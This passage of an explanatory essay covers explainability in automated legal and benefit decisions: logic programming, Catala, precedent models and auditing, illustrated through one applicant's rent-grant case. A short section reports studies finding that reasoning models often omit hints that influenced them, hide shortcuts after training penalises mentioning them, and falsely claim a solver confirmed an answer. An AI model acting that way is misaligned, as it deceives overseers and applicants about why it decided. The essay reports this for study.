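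These results concern predictions of whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can verify when the decision is made. Benefit decisions are easier to contest because the statute determines the right answer independently of the model. Civio could therefore expose errors in the software for Spain's electricity subsidy without seeing its code, and an explanation from the software would have added little.

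Challenging an explanation may do nothing to overturn the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging a different system's approximation of the model. The agency could admit that the explanation was poor and still stand by the decision.

### When the model writes its own reasons

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary legal prose, unlike LIME, which gives weights. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the answer may depend on it. But even when the legal argument is sound, something else may have caused the answer.

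Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint towards a particular answer to the question. When the hint influences the model, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mentioned the hint in only 39 percent of these cases. *Lie to Me* repeated the test and got 74.8 percent. It suggests several causes for the gap: its hints were more explicit, it counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

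So a single percentage is weak evidence of how faithful written reasoning is in general, and DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model. But both experiments found that the model often left out something that had influenced it. There has been progress. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

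Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, it may stop mentioning them but keep taking them. Google reported in October 2026 that this happened in one of its training runs. A model may even write that a solver confirmed its answer when it never ran one.

An applicant who contests a decision has good grounds to demand a review if her nationality appears in the model's reasoning, but nationality may still have played a part even if it doesn't appear there.

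### What citations add

Legal research tools tie a language model's answers to sources so that they can be checked. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database of real cases and statutes for relevant passages, and the model then writes its answer from them. A reader can open the cited case, and software can confirm that the case exists and contains the quoted words.

These checks do not show that the case supports the point. A model may describe the losing side's argument as the court's ruling, or miss a later judgment that overruled the case. It may also cite only the authorities that favour its answer, and a reader who looks them all up will not notice what is missing. A correct citation also does not prove that the case influenced the answer.

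UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that retrieval-based legal research tools hallucinate 17 to 33 percent of the time. The figures come from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and co-authors, so they may not describe today's tools. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), the law professor Daniel Ho says that "we know surprisingly little" about how well legal AI systems perform. Good tests are expensive, much of the data is confidential, and whoever runs the tests has their own interests.

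Invented authorities are the easiest of these errors to detect, yet they keep reaching the courts. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin collects decisions about them in an online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal AI company Vaquill reports that the count had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

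With few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fabrications that nobody noticed. It cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Part of the increase in cases may reflect wider use of AI.

In an explicit architecture, by contrast, the citation is attached to the rule that the solver ran. The programmer may have misread the cited provision, but a reviewer can compare the rule with the provision.

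### What auditors can learn from the model itself

Defenders of opaque models can reply that explanations matter less if independent auditors can test the model directly. How much access auditors need is disputed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that they should at least be able to submit queries of their choice. The answers are unquestionably the system's own behaviour, whereas people can disagree about what the finished system does when they are judging from its code or training data. Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets than inspecting the code.

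Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes that the system complies with the law unless the results would be very unlikely from a compliant system. The threshold for "very unlikely" determines how often auditors would wrongly accuse a lawful system, much as a standard of proof does in court.

An auditor can learn quite a lot about a single decision by querying the model. If the agency has stored Ana's file and the version of the model that refused her claim, the auditor can change the entry for her flat from "fit" to "unfit" and run the model again. If the model still refuses the claim, it has failed to apply section 3 to a fact that should have decided the case, and Ana should win if her flat really is unfit. If the model grants the claim, the auditor knows that the entry made the difference. The test is less conclusive when a language model reads a whole inspection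 report, because a small change in wording, or just a second run, might also change the answer.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and ordinary tests miss unusual failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault. They therefore recommend giving auditors access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and letting them retrain it experimentally. Auditors should also see the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results, they argue. To limit leaks, a developer could let auditors run any procedure on the model without letting them copy it.

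Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal the developers' intentions and may be insufficient for legal recourse. They object mainly to making full access the standard, because an audit that must work for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

For Ana's appeal, the documents may be more useful than the weights. They could show that the developers trained the model on refusals that courts later overturned, or knew it mishandled homeowners' claims. Access to the weights helps an auditor find failures faster, but a neural network's weights contain no readable version of section 3.

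Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computation. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. This can provide evidence about causes of the output that the model's written reasons leave out. Freiesleben and colleagues believe such methods would still not be enough on their own to overturn a decision, but they have not proved it.

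In Ana's case, researchers might find that the network had inferred an immigrant background from her file and that suppressing this inference reversed the refusal. That would be strong evidence that the refusal rested on an unlawful ground, even if her file never mentioned where she came from. A search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence that the decision was lawful, because researchers cannot yet account for everything a large network computes.

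## Writing statutes as executable rules with exceptions

A rule base contains a readable version of section 3 because a person wrote it there. The classic way to write a rule base is logic programming, in which a programmer expresses the statute in a restricted form of logic and a general-purpose solver works out what follows for each applicant. The method is simple enough to carry out by hand.

### Ana's case as a logic program

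The basic unit is the Horn clause, a rule with exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions, such as "A if B and C". A clause without conditions is a fact, such as "Ana is a tenant". Strict Horn clauses contain no "not", which makes exceptions hard to write, so legal programs use an extended form that allows "not" in front of a condition. The rent statute needs three of these extended rules, in which X stands for any person and H for any home.

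```
1. X gets the grant
      if X is a tenant
      and X's yearly income is under 20,000 euros
      and not [section 2 excludes X]

2. section 2 excludes X
      if X owns H
      and not [section 3 exempts H]

3. section 3 exempts H
      if H is unfit to live in
```

Ana's file adds four facts. She is a tenant, she earns 18,500 euros, she owns the flat, and an official has found the flat unfit to live in.

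The solver uses backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back to the facts. To show that Ana gets the grant, it finds rule 1, which has that conclusion, and treats the rule's three conditions as new questions. It repeats this until it reaches facts. It handles conditions with "not" by negation as failure, which means that "not [P]" holds if every attempt to show P fails. The trace of Ana's case looks like this.

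```
Does Ana get the grant?                       try rule 1
  Is Ana a tenant?                            yes (lease)
  Is her income under 20,000 euros?           yes (payslips: 18,500)
  not [section 2 excludes Ana]?               try rule 2
     Does Ana own a home?                     yes (land register: the flat)
     not [section 3 exempts the flat]?        try rule 3
        Is the flat unfit to live in?         yes (official's finding)
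        so section 3 exempts the flat
     this condition fails
     so section 2 does not exclude Ana
  this condition holds
Ana gets the grant.
```

The solver tries to prove that section 2 excludes Ana, but section 3 blocks the proof. The solver infers from this failure, rather than from a direct proof, that section 2 does not exclude her.

### When a fact is missing

Suppose the inspector is off sick and nobody has entered a finding about the flat. The solver looks for "the flat is unfit to live in", finds nothing, and treats the statement as false. Section 3 then provides no exemption, section 2 excludes Ana, and the program refuses her claim. The trace is complete and every step follows the rules, but the refusal depends on missing information.

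A missing fact can also help an applicant. If the land register is offline, the solver cannot show that Ana owns a home, so she gets the grant whatever state the flat is in. The direction of the error can depend on how a rule is worded. A programmer might have written rule 2 as "X owns H and H is fit to live in", which appears to state the same law. The two versions always agree when the files are complete, but may differ when facts are missing.

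| Missing from Ana's file | Rule 2 says "not unfit" | Rule 2 says "fit" |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Refused | Refused |
| Land register entry | Granted | Granted |
| Inspector's finding | Refused | Granted |

Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any statement it cannot derive from its facts and rules as false. This is safe for a complete list, such as the territories that count as British dependencies, but not for most facts about a person's life. A programmer can reduce the resulting errors by having the solver prompt the user for a missing fact or return a conditional answer, such as "Ana gets the grant if the flat is unfit to live in".

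### The British Nationality Act program

Both remedies appear in the best-known attempt to run a real statute this way, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). The group chose a 1981 Act that was controversial, fairly self-contained and still free of case law when they began. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. The group used Prolog, a programming language that runs extended Horn clauses by backward chaining. They estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules, too many for their small computers, so they ran about 150 rules on how people acquire citizenship.

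In one published session, a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user for when and where Peter was born, and then for who his father is. Instead of answering, the user can type "why" to see the rules that led to the question: a father is a parent, a parent with British citizenship makes Peter qualify under section 1(1), and so on. Once the program has concluded that Peter is a citizen, the user can type "how" to see the rule it used and the conditions it established, and can then request the proof of any condition. These explanations are faithful because the program prints the same rules that it runs. They do not include Sadri's reasons for reading a section one way rather than another.

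For vague phrases such as "good character", the group assumed that the phrase applied and added it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Vagueness and ambiguity caused less trouble than the group had expected, and the main difficulties came from other sources.

Later sections repeatedly required changes to earlier rules. The first version of the rule for section 1(1) concluded only that someone is a British citizen. But section 1(3) gives certain people who are not citizens under the first two subsections a right to register, so the program also had to record the subsection under which someone became a citizen and the date. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "parent of" had to become "parent of on a certain date" in every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues write that once there were hundreds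 of rules, the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck".

Section 1(2) exposed the limits of negation as failure. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A programmer might write the condition as "not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]". If both occurrences of "not" mean failure to prove, the program cannot show that either parent qualifies, because the parents are unknown. It therefore concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent, and withholds the citizenship that the section is meant to provide.

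To repair the rule, the group replaced the inner "not" with a condition that a person could positively show, namely that both parents are known and neither qualifies. Working out every way a parent might fail to qualify would have taken too many rules, so the program asks the user instead. The program must still withdraw a citizenship it had already confirmed if someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies. The group found nothing in the Act about that event.

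They also struggled with phrases about what would have happened, such as a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". They wrote one set of rules for people who were alive on the relevant date and another for people who died before it. This worked but was tedious, and it produced the long list of conditions that the drafters had used the phrase to avoid.

Three years later, Robert Kowalski, one of the group, returned to the problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski, 1989). He points out that statutes often use "if" without "only if", and that negation as failure adds the "only if" whether or not the legislature meant it. The Nationality Act sometimes states the "only if" expressly, as when it provides that nobody shall have the status of a British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Kowalski proposes to let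 a program infer that something is false from the failure to prove it only for concepts that someone has declared complete. In Ana's case, an agency might declare the land register complete and the file of inspection reports incomplete. The program would then have to ask about a missing inspection, but it could still infer from the register that an applicant owns no home.

### Three ways to handle exceptions

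The rules for Ana build each exception into the rule it limits. Rule 1 has to mention section 2, although section 1 of the statute does not. If parliament adds another exclusion, someone has to find and edit rule 1 as well. Researchers have developed several logics that keep an exception separate, as a statute does.

Defeasible logic uses rules that hold unless an exception or a stronger rule applies, and the programmer states separately which rule is stronger. Section 1 becomes "tenants with a low income normally get the grant", section 2 becomes "home owners normally do not", and a third line gives section 2 priority over section 1. A conclusion follows if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite loses to a stronger one. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the same device for court precedents, with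 one rule for the plaintiff, one for the defendant, and a priority that records which won.

In an argumentation framework, rules produce arguments, and arguments can attack one another. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an argument may rest on assumptions, and another argument attacks it by showing that the contrary of an assumption holds. In the paper's example, everybody is innocent on the assumption that they are not guilty. Bob was caught in the act, which shows that he is guilty and defeats the argument for his innocence. Nothing attacks the argument for Mary's innocence. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and every argument outside the set is attacked by at least one member.

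Ana's case has three arguments. The first is that she gets the grant, assuming that section 2 does not exclude her. The second is that section 2 does exclude her, assuming that section 3 does not exempt the flat. The third, supported by the official's finding, is that section 3 exempts the flat. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it defeats the second. The second was the only attack on the first, so Ana's claim to the grant succeeds. Lawyers would argue the case in a similar way, and the defeated argument stays on the record.

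Default logic states what holds normally and under which exceptions it does not. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law that researchers at the French computing institute Inria created, is built around it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, give the language an exact definition. Each value in a program takes the form

⟨exceptions | condition :- result⟩

and the program evaluates it in a fixed way:

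- If exactly one exception yields a value, that value is the answer, and the program does not look at the condition.
- If no exception yields a value and the condition is true, the answer is the result.
- If no exception yields a value and the condition is false, the answer is empty, and the next rule up decides.
- If two or more exceptions yield values, the program stops with a conflict error.

The answer to a yes-or-no question starts as "no", so Ana has no grant until a rule gives her one. Section 3 awards no money and only switches section 2 off, so the program needs one value for whether section 2 is on and another for whether Ana gets the grant.

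| Rule | If the flat is unfit | If the flat is fit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3, an exception to section 2: section 2 is off if the home is unfit | Off | Empty |
| Section 2: on if the applicant owns a home | Off, taken from section 3 | On |
| Exception to section 1: no grant if section 2 is on | Empty | No grant |
| Section 1: grant if the applicant is a tenant with an income under 20,000 euros | Grant | No grant, taken from the exception |

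If section 3 were written as an exception to section 2 that awards the grant, a millionaire with a ruin in the country would get the grant too. Once an exception yields a value, Catala ignores the conditions of the rules above it, including the income limit. This version would save a line and give the same result for Ana. A lawyer who reads only section 3 beside its code may well miss the error, but a test with a rich owner of a ruin would catch it.

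### When rules of equal rank conflict

Suppose parliament adds two exceptions to section 1. Tenants with a student loan do not get the grant, and tenants with a child under three get it whatever they earn. Leila has a student loan and a baby, and the statute has no rule for which exception prevails.

None of the three logics resolves the conflict. In defeasible logic, each rule blocks the other and neither conclusion follows. An argumentation framework yields two acceptable sets of arguments, one in which Leila gets the grant and one in which she does not. Catala stops with a conflict error and reports where both rules are. An ordinary program with a list of if-then checks would usually return whichever answer came first in the code, so the programmer would have decided a legal question without meaning to.

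Stopping is the better result, since the gap is in the statute and a programmer has no authority to fill it. But under Catala's definition, the program also stops in some harmless cases. If two exceptions of equal rank both rule out the grant, the program reports a conflict even though they agree, and the programmer has to combine them or rank one above the other.

### Who has to prove the exception

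Judges must decide a case even when a fact remains unproven, and the burden of proof determines which party then loses. PROLEG, a system that Ken Satoh and colleagues in Tokyo built on Prolog, models the method Japanese judges learn for deciding civil cases. Each rule lists the conditions for a legal claim, and a separate statement lists the exceptions. The party relying on the rule must prove its conditions, and the opponent must prove an exception. An exception can have its own exceptions, which the first party must prove.

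If Ana sued for the grant under such rules, she would have to prove that she is a tenant with a low income. The agency would have to prove that she owns a home, and Ana would then have to prove that the home is unfit. If the judge remained unsure whether it was unfit, Ana would lose. Negation as failure gave the same result when the inspector was off sick, but the result now has a legal basis, and Ana has had the chance to bring evidence. PROLEG can treat "not proven" as "not so" because the court has finished hearing the evidence. An agency with an incomplete file is in a different position, particularly in countries such as Germany, where benefit law requires the authority to investigate the facts itself.

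Keeping the rule and the exception separate shows who must prove what. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, part of the documentation for the legal programming language L4, notes that merging them into one formula loses this information. For example, "a tenant with a low income who owns either no home or an unfit one" describes exactly the people who qualify under the rent statute, but it seems to require Ana to prove that she owns no home, which the statute's layout does not. A reviewer would also have to check that the merged formula is equivalent to the statute, in addition to checking that the programmer copied each condition correctly.

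### Duties and permissions

So far every statement has been true, false or unknown. Duties do not fit this scheme, because people can break them. Suppose the rent statute requires Ana to report a pay rise within a month, and to repay part of the grant if she does not. If the rule base contains "Ana reports the rise within a month" as a conclusion, the solver will infer that she reported it. If the rule base marks the statement false because she did not report the rise, it no longer records the duty whose breach makes her liable to repay. The program needs to record both that Ana ought to report and that she did not, and to derive a breach from the two together.

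Kowalski discusses a provision of the Nationality Act that forbids the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. If a programmer writes this as an ordinary rule, the program can infer from any deprivation that the Secretary of State was satisfied, so the rule prevents nothing. Kowalski instead treats it as an integrity constraint, a statement that the facts and rules together must never contradict. A deprivation without the required belief then violates the constraint. He shows how a program can enforce many such prohibitions by adding a condition to the rules they limit, but leaves duties to act for further research.

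Deontic logic adds operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", and some systems combine it with defeasible rules. An act may be permitted because no rule forbids it or because a rule expressly allows it. If no rule forbids Ana to let a room, she may do so, but a new ban on subletting would end that freedom. An express permission in the statute might survive the ban as an exception. Computing an entitlement rarely requires deontic logic, which helps explain why tax and benefit rules are easier to automate than rules on how officials or contract partners must behave.

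### Code beside the law

A correct logic is of little use if nobody can tell which provision a line of code implements. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, quotes an expression from the tax authority's published income tax program and says that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it represents. Merigoux (2022) describes a similar problem with French housing benefit, which has six methods of calculation and four formulas. The family benefits agency, CNAF, ran the calculation partly in public but unreadable COBOL code from about 1997 and partly in a newer commercial system whose code was unpublished. The Catala team had wanted to compare the code with the law, but decided to write the calculation again themselves.

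In Catala, the programmer pastes in the text of the statute and writes the code for each paragraph directly below it, so when parliament amends a paragraph, the code to review is easy to find. This works because Catala lets the programmer state a general rule first and its exceptions later, in the order legislatures write them, whereas in most programming languages the programmer normally puts the most specific case first.

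According to Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers in French agencies usually write a specification in plain language, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute. In the administration where the team held interviews, programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the specification meant. The team prefers to have a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, though this is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15 percent of section 121 of the US tax code, on profits from selling a home, which a lawyer on the project considered one of the hardest sections. The team estimates that a small group could formalise the whole US tax code in a few years, but that is a large extrapolation from 15 percent of one section.

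Because Catala has an exact definition, Merigoux and colleagues could prove mathematically that translating its exceptions into an ordinary programming language preserves their meaning. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The proof runs to about 3,500 lines, and while working on it they found that the theorem they had first set out to prove was false. The proof does not cover every feature of the language, and the compiler that people use is separate code, which the team compared with the proven version by eye. Above all, no proof can show that the Catala code matches the statute's meaning, because the statute has no mathematical definition to compare it with.

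People have to check that part, and a small trial suggests how well they can. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law graduates, none of whom had programmed before, the code for the opening paragraph of section 121. The researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison in the code, so that "at most" became "at least". After a question session, seven graduates said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of the seven had spotted the mistake. The researchers find this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction to the language. But the other five were ready to approve code that reversed a condition of the statute. An agency that relies on lawyers to review its code should occasionally plant errors in it to measure how many they find.

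Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports that by 2026 the project had carried out two proofs of concept with French authorities, one with CNAF and one with the tax authority DGFiP. A proof of concept shows that a calculation can be done in Catala, but this falls short of using it to pay benefits every month. OCaml's *package catala* still describes the software as a research project with an unstable compiler that lacks some features.

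The Catala project's handbook also argues against the common practice of automating simple cases and leaving complicated ones to agency staff, on the grounds that it widens the digital divide and confuses both claimants and caseworkers. This criticism is fair when an agency leaves out difficult rules to save money. It is weaker where the law itself calls for judgment, as with "unfit to live in", because more programming would not settle the question.

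### Formalisation as interpretation

The main objection to all these methods is that translating a statute into code requires interpreting it. The programmer decides what the law means, in advance and for everyone, and the program then appears merely to apply it.

Programmers sometimes have to fill gaps in a statute or approximate it when they turn it into code. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two years in total. To encode this in Catala, the team had to specify whether the periods of ownership and residence may fall at different times and how many days a year has, which they found in a regulation (365). The British nationality program makes an abandoned baby a citizen on the day somebody finds it, because the date of birth is usually unknown. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" acknowledges that this only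 approximates the Act.

Even Ana's three short sections do not specify whether income means income before or after tax, or whether someone who inherited a tenth of a house owns a home. They also leave unclear whether an applicant qualifies if she owns both a sound house and a ruin. Rule 2 excludes her because of the sound house, but a form with one box for "home unfit to live in" might accept her because of the ruin. Both are plausible ways to encode the same text, and either programmer could have written theirs without noticing that there was a choice.

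Programmers can encode the same law in ways that produce very different results. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2016), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. Each worked alone from the same record of one car's speed during an hour-long commute and the limits on the road. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, so a single stretch of fast driving counted as many offences. The law set the limit, but the programmers had to decide how long an offence lasts and how much excess to tolerate. One group worked from a specification that a lawyer had reviewed, and their results still differed, though by less.

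The programmers had no legal training, and a speed limit usually leaves more of its application unspecified than a benefit statute does, so we cannot infer from the spread how often professional teams would disagree. But experienced teams do disagree. Merigoux and colleagues wrote the French family benefits in Catala, in about 1,500 lines including the text of the law, and compared the result with OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits that powers an official online simulator. OpenFisca omitted an article under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. Its maintainers corrected the code after the team reported the error. This was an oversight with a right answer, unlike the choice of a tolerance for speeding, and an agency that compares two programs needs someone to go back to the statute to determine which kind of disagreement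 it has found.

An opaque model also applies an interpretation of the statute, so the objection gives an agency no reason to prefer one. It does count against the claim that a rule base contains the law itself. A rule base contains one reading of the law, which the agency should be prepared to defend in court like any other. It also matters who chose that reading. If the reading that a tenth of a house counts as a home came from a contractor or a language model, no accountable official may have considered the point, and every applicant with a small inheritance will receive the same refusal. An agency can reduce this risk by having two people encode each section separately and running both versions on the same invented families. Where the answers differ, a lawyer with the authority to decide can choose a reading and write the reason beside the code.

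## Reasoning from past cases with named factors

The rent statute does not define "unfit to live in", but tribunals must still apply the phrase, and later applicants can cite each ruling as precedent. A system can store these rulings in readable form, as lists of features that favoured one side or the other, and work out which rulings matter in a new case.

### How HYPO and CATO argue

Research on this approach began with American trade secret law. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented the HYPO program in 1987, and Vincent Aleven later built CATO at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students to argue from cases. HYPO places many facts on a scale, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. CATO simplifies them to factors that are either present or absent. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reprints CATO's catalogue of 26 factors, 13 for each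 side. For example, a signed nondisclosure agreement favours the plaintiff, and a product that others could reverse-engineer favours the defendant.

Suppose a sauce maker sues a rival for copying its recipe. The maker kept the recipe in a safe and the rival knew it was confidential, but any good cook could work it out from a jar of the sauce. Years earlier, a glue maker won a similar case. It had also guarded a formula that others could have worked out, but its rival had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

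HYPO generates arguments for both sides of such a dispute in three steps. First, it cites the glue case for the sauce maker and lists the factors the two cases share. It then argues for the rival, who signed nothing, and looks for similar cases that a defendant won. Finally, it answers the rival's points for the sauce maker. It doesn't pick a winner. The printed argument includes a case and a factor for every point, so an opposing lawyer can deny that the factor was present or cite a better case.

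*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) turns CATO's treatment of differences between cases into exact rules. A distinction is either a factor that helped the precedent's winner and is missing from the current case, or a factor that hurts that side in the current case and was absent from the precedent. The missing agreement is therefore a distinction. How much it matters depends on a hierarchy in which factors support broader concerns, such as whether the rival had to keep the recipe confidential. The sauce maker can downplay the missing agreement if another of its factors supports the same concern, as the rival's knowledge arguably does. The rival can emphasise it if the sauce maker has nothing else to support one of the concerns. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

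### When a precedent binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments, but they do not determine when a court must follow a precedent. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out two accounts of this proposed by the philosopher John Horty. Both accounts describe a decided case by its factors, its outcome, and the reason the court gave, which is made up of one or more of the factors that favoured the winner.

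- **The result model** compares whole cases. A precedent forces the same outcome if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. It must have every factor that helped the winner, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.
- **The reason model** follows the court's stated reason. The precedent ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case. A later court may reach any decision that does not contradict the existing rankings, and an outcome is forced if every reason for the other outcome would contradict them.

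The two tests look quite different but are close relatives. Write X⁺ for the precedent's factors in favour of its outcome, X⁻ for those against, R for the stated reason, and Y⁺ and Y⁻ for the new case's factors for and against that same outcome. If the stored precedents do not contradict one another, then a precedent forces its outcome when

result model: X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

reason model: R ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻

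where "⊆" means "is contained in". Since R is part of X⁺, the reason model forces everything that the result model forces, and often more.

Suppose the agency disputes that Ana's flat is unfit, and she takes the case to a tribunal. The flat has no heating and is damp, but repairs would be cheap. The tribunal holds that the flat is unfit because it has no heating. The next applicant, Ben, owns a dry flat with a collapsed stair and no heating, and repairs would again be cheap.

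| | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Factors Ben's flat must have | No heating, damp | No heating |
| Opposing factors it may have | Cheap repair | Cheap repair |
| Outcome for Ben | Open, because the flat is not damp | Unfit |

If an official found Ben's flat fit because repairs are cheap, that decision would rank cheap repair above the lack of heating. Ana's tribunal ranked them the other way round, so the reason model rules the decision out. Under the result model the official may decide either way. The model only checks whether the same factors are present, so it can't treat a collapsed stair as worse than damp, as most people would. *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* discusses versions that bring back HYPO's scales, criticises Horty's own attempt to do this for the reason model, and offers an alternative.

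Under both models, the precedent does not bind the agency if there is a new point in the agency's favour. For instance, if the city has lent Ben electric heaters, the official is free to find the flat fit, because the tribunal never weighed that against a lack of heating.

The reason model decides more cases, but it depends on later courts respecting the stated reason, and Mullins points out that they sometimes rewrite it. A later tribunal could say that Ana won because her flat both had no heating and was damp, and Ben's case would then be open again. The House of Lords similarly narrowed an old doctrine that protected employers when one employee injured another, confining it to employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, they can narrow every precedent to its full set of facts, and the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model.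 He proposes treating such rewriting as a restricted form of overruling that needs its own justification. This suggests that a database of precedents should record every edit to a stated reason, including when it was made, who made it and why.

The agency might instead argue that Ben's dry walls count as a factor for "fit". That seems reasonable here, but a program can't count every missing factor as a point for the other side. As Mullins notes, bribing a competitor's employee counts against a defendant in a trade secret case, but not bribing anyone doesn't count in the defendant's favour. A missing entry for damp may also just mean that nobody checked.

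Real collections of precedents contain contradictions too. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models (2025)* describes two trade secret cases in which the plaintiff won the first but lost the second, even though the second was stronger for the plaintiff. Together, such precedents can require a third case to be decided for both sides at once. The paper adds courts and dates to the model. A lawyer would look at these first when two precedents conflict.

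### From factors to a verdict

Comparing sets of factors works for a single question, but most legal claims involve several questions, and a factor that matters for one may be irrelevant to another. An abstract dialectical framework arranges the questions in a network, usually a tree. Each node is a statement with its own acceptance condition, which determines whether the system accepts the statement based on the nodes below it. These conditions make the framework more flexible than the argumentation frameworks described earlier, in which arguments can only attack one another.

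ANGELIC, a method from the University of Liverpool, builds such trees for areas of law. The verdict is at the top, with issues below it, then factors, then questions of fact for the user. A small tree for the rent statute might look like this.

```
Is the home unfit to live in?
   1. yes, if it has no heating            (Ana's case)
   2. no, if repairs would be cheap
   3. yes, if it is damp or access is unsafe
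   4. otherwise no                         (the applicant must prove it)

Is access unsafe?
   1. yes, if the stair has collapsed
   2. otherwise no
```

The program applies the first line that fits. For Ben's flat, line 1 gives the result the reason model requires. Line 2 is more doubtful, because no tribunal has decided whether cheap repair outweighs a collapsed stair in a heated flat. Abstract dialectical frameworks originally had a third value, "undecided", and a designer who keeps it can have the system abstain in such cases.

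Scholars also disagree about whether precedents bind at the middle levels of a tree. Suppose the tribunal had held that a lack of heating makes a flat unhealthy in winter, and that this unhealthiness outweighs cheap repair. If another applicant's flat has heating but is unhealthy in winter because its windows have no glass, the earlier ranking might bind the official even though the two flats have no defect in common. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that such middle-level concepts play no role in determining when a precedent binds. Canavotto and Horty defend a role for them in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*.

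### The human rights court study

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) ran the best-known test of ANGELIC on a court's real decisions. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, they modelled Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They built the tree from legal guides to the article rather than from individual judgments, and implemented it in Prolog. The program prints a sentence for every node, so the explanation follows the route to the verdict.

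They tested the program on 40 cases, ten of which they had already used on an earlier version. The European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 15 of the 30 new cases. The program got one of the 30 wrong, and its accuracy over all 40 was 97 percent. An earlier machine-learning system had scored 84 percent on 80 Article 6 cases.

The comparison is biased towards the tree because the researchers read the judgments themselves and gave their program a list of factors, whereas the machine-learning system worked from the text of each case. Those judgments also contain the outcome, and judges tend to describe the facts in a way that fits their conclusion. The study is therefore good evidence that the tree represents Article 6 well, but weak evidence about how accurately a lawyer using it could predict a pending case. Collenette and colleagues say that predicting pending cases is much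 harder. JURI Says, a machine-learning system that forecasts new cases from the same court, had been right only 59.1 percent of the time since its launch.

The team also built a website that helps people find out whether the court would consider their application. The court rejects about 90 percent of applications as inadmissible. Users answer one question at a time until the result is settled, and the website explains only the part of the tree that decided it. Most of the 14 lawyers who tried it thought its explanations justified its recommendations. One asked for references to the key cases, which the program did not give, so a user can see which answer made an application inadmissible but can't trace the rule to its legal source. The researchers expected that linking each condition to its statute or case would be fairly easy.

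Later work focused on the court's backlog and the work of coding cases. Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues describe one tool to reduce the number of incorrectly completed application forms and another to identify inadmissible claims. In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) had people annotate human rights cases, then trained neural networks to assign factors at three levels of the tree. More recently, researchers have asked language models to do all the reasoning from facts to outcome. In one setting of *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of freedom of expression cases, the prompt contains a summary of the facts but no tree, and the model has to forecast the outcome step by step, citing the numbered facts and the court's case law.

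### Deciding which factors a text contains

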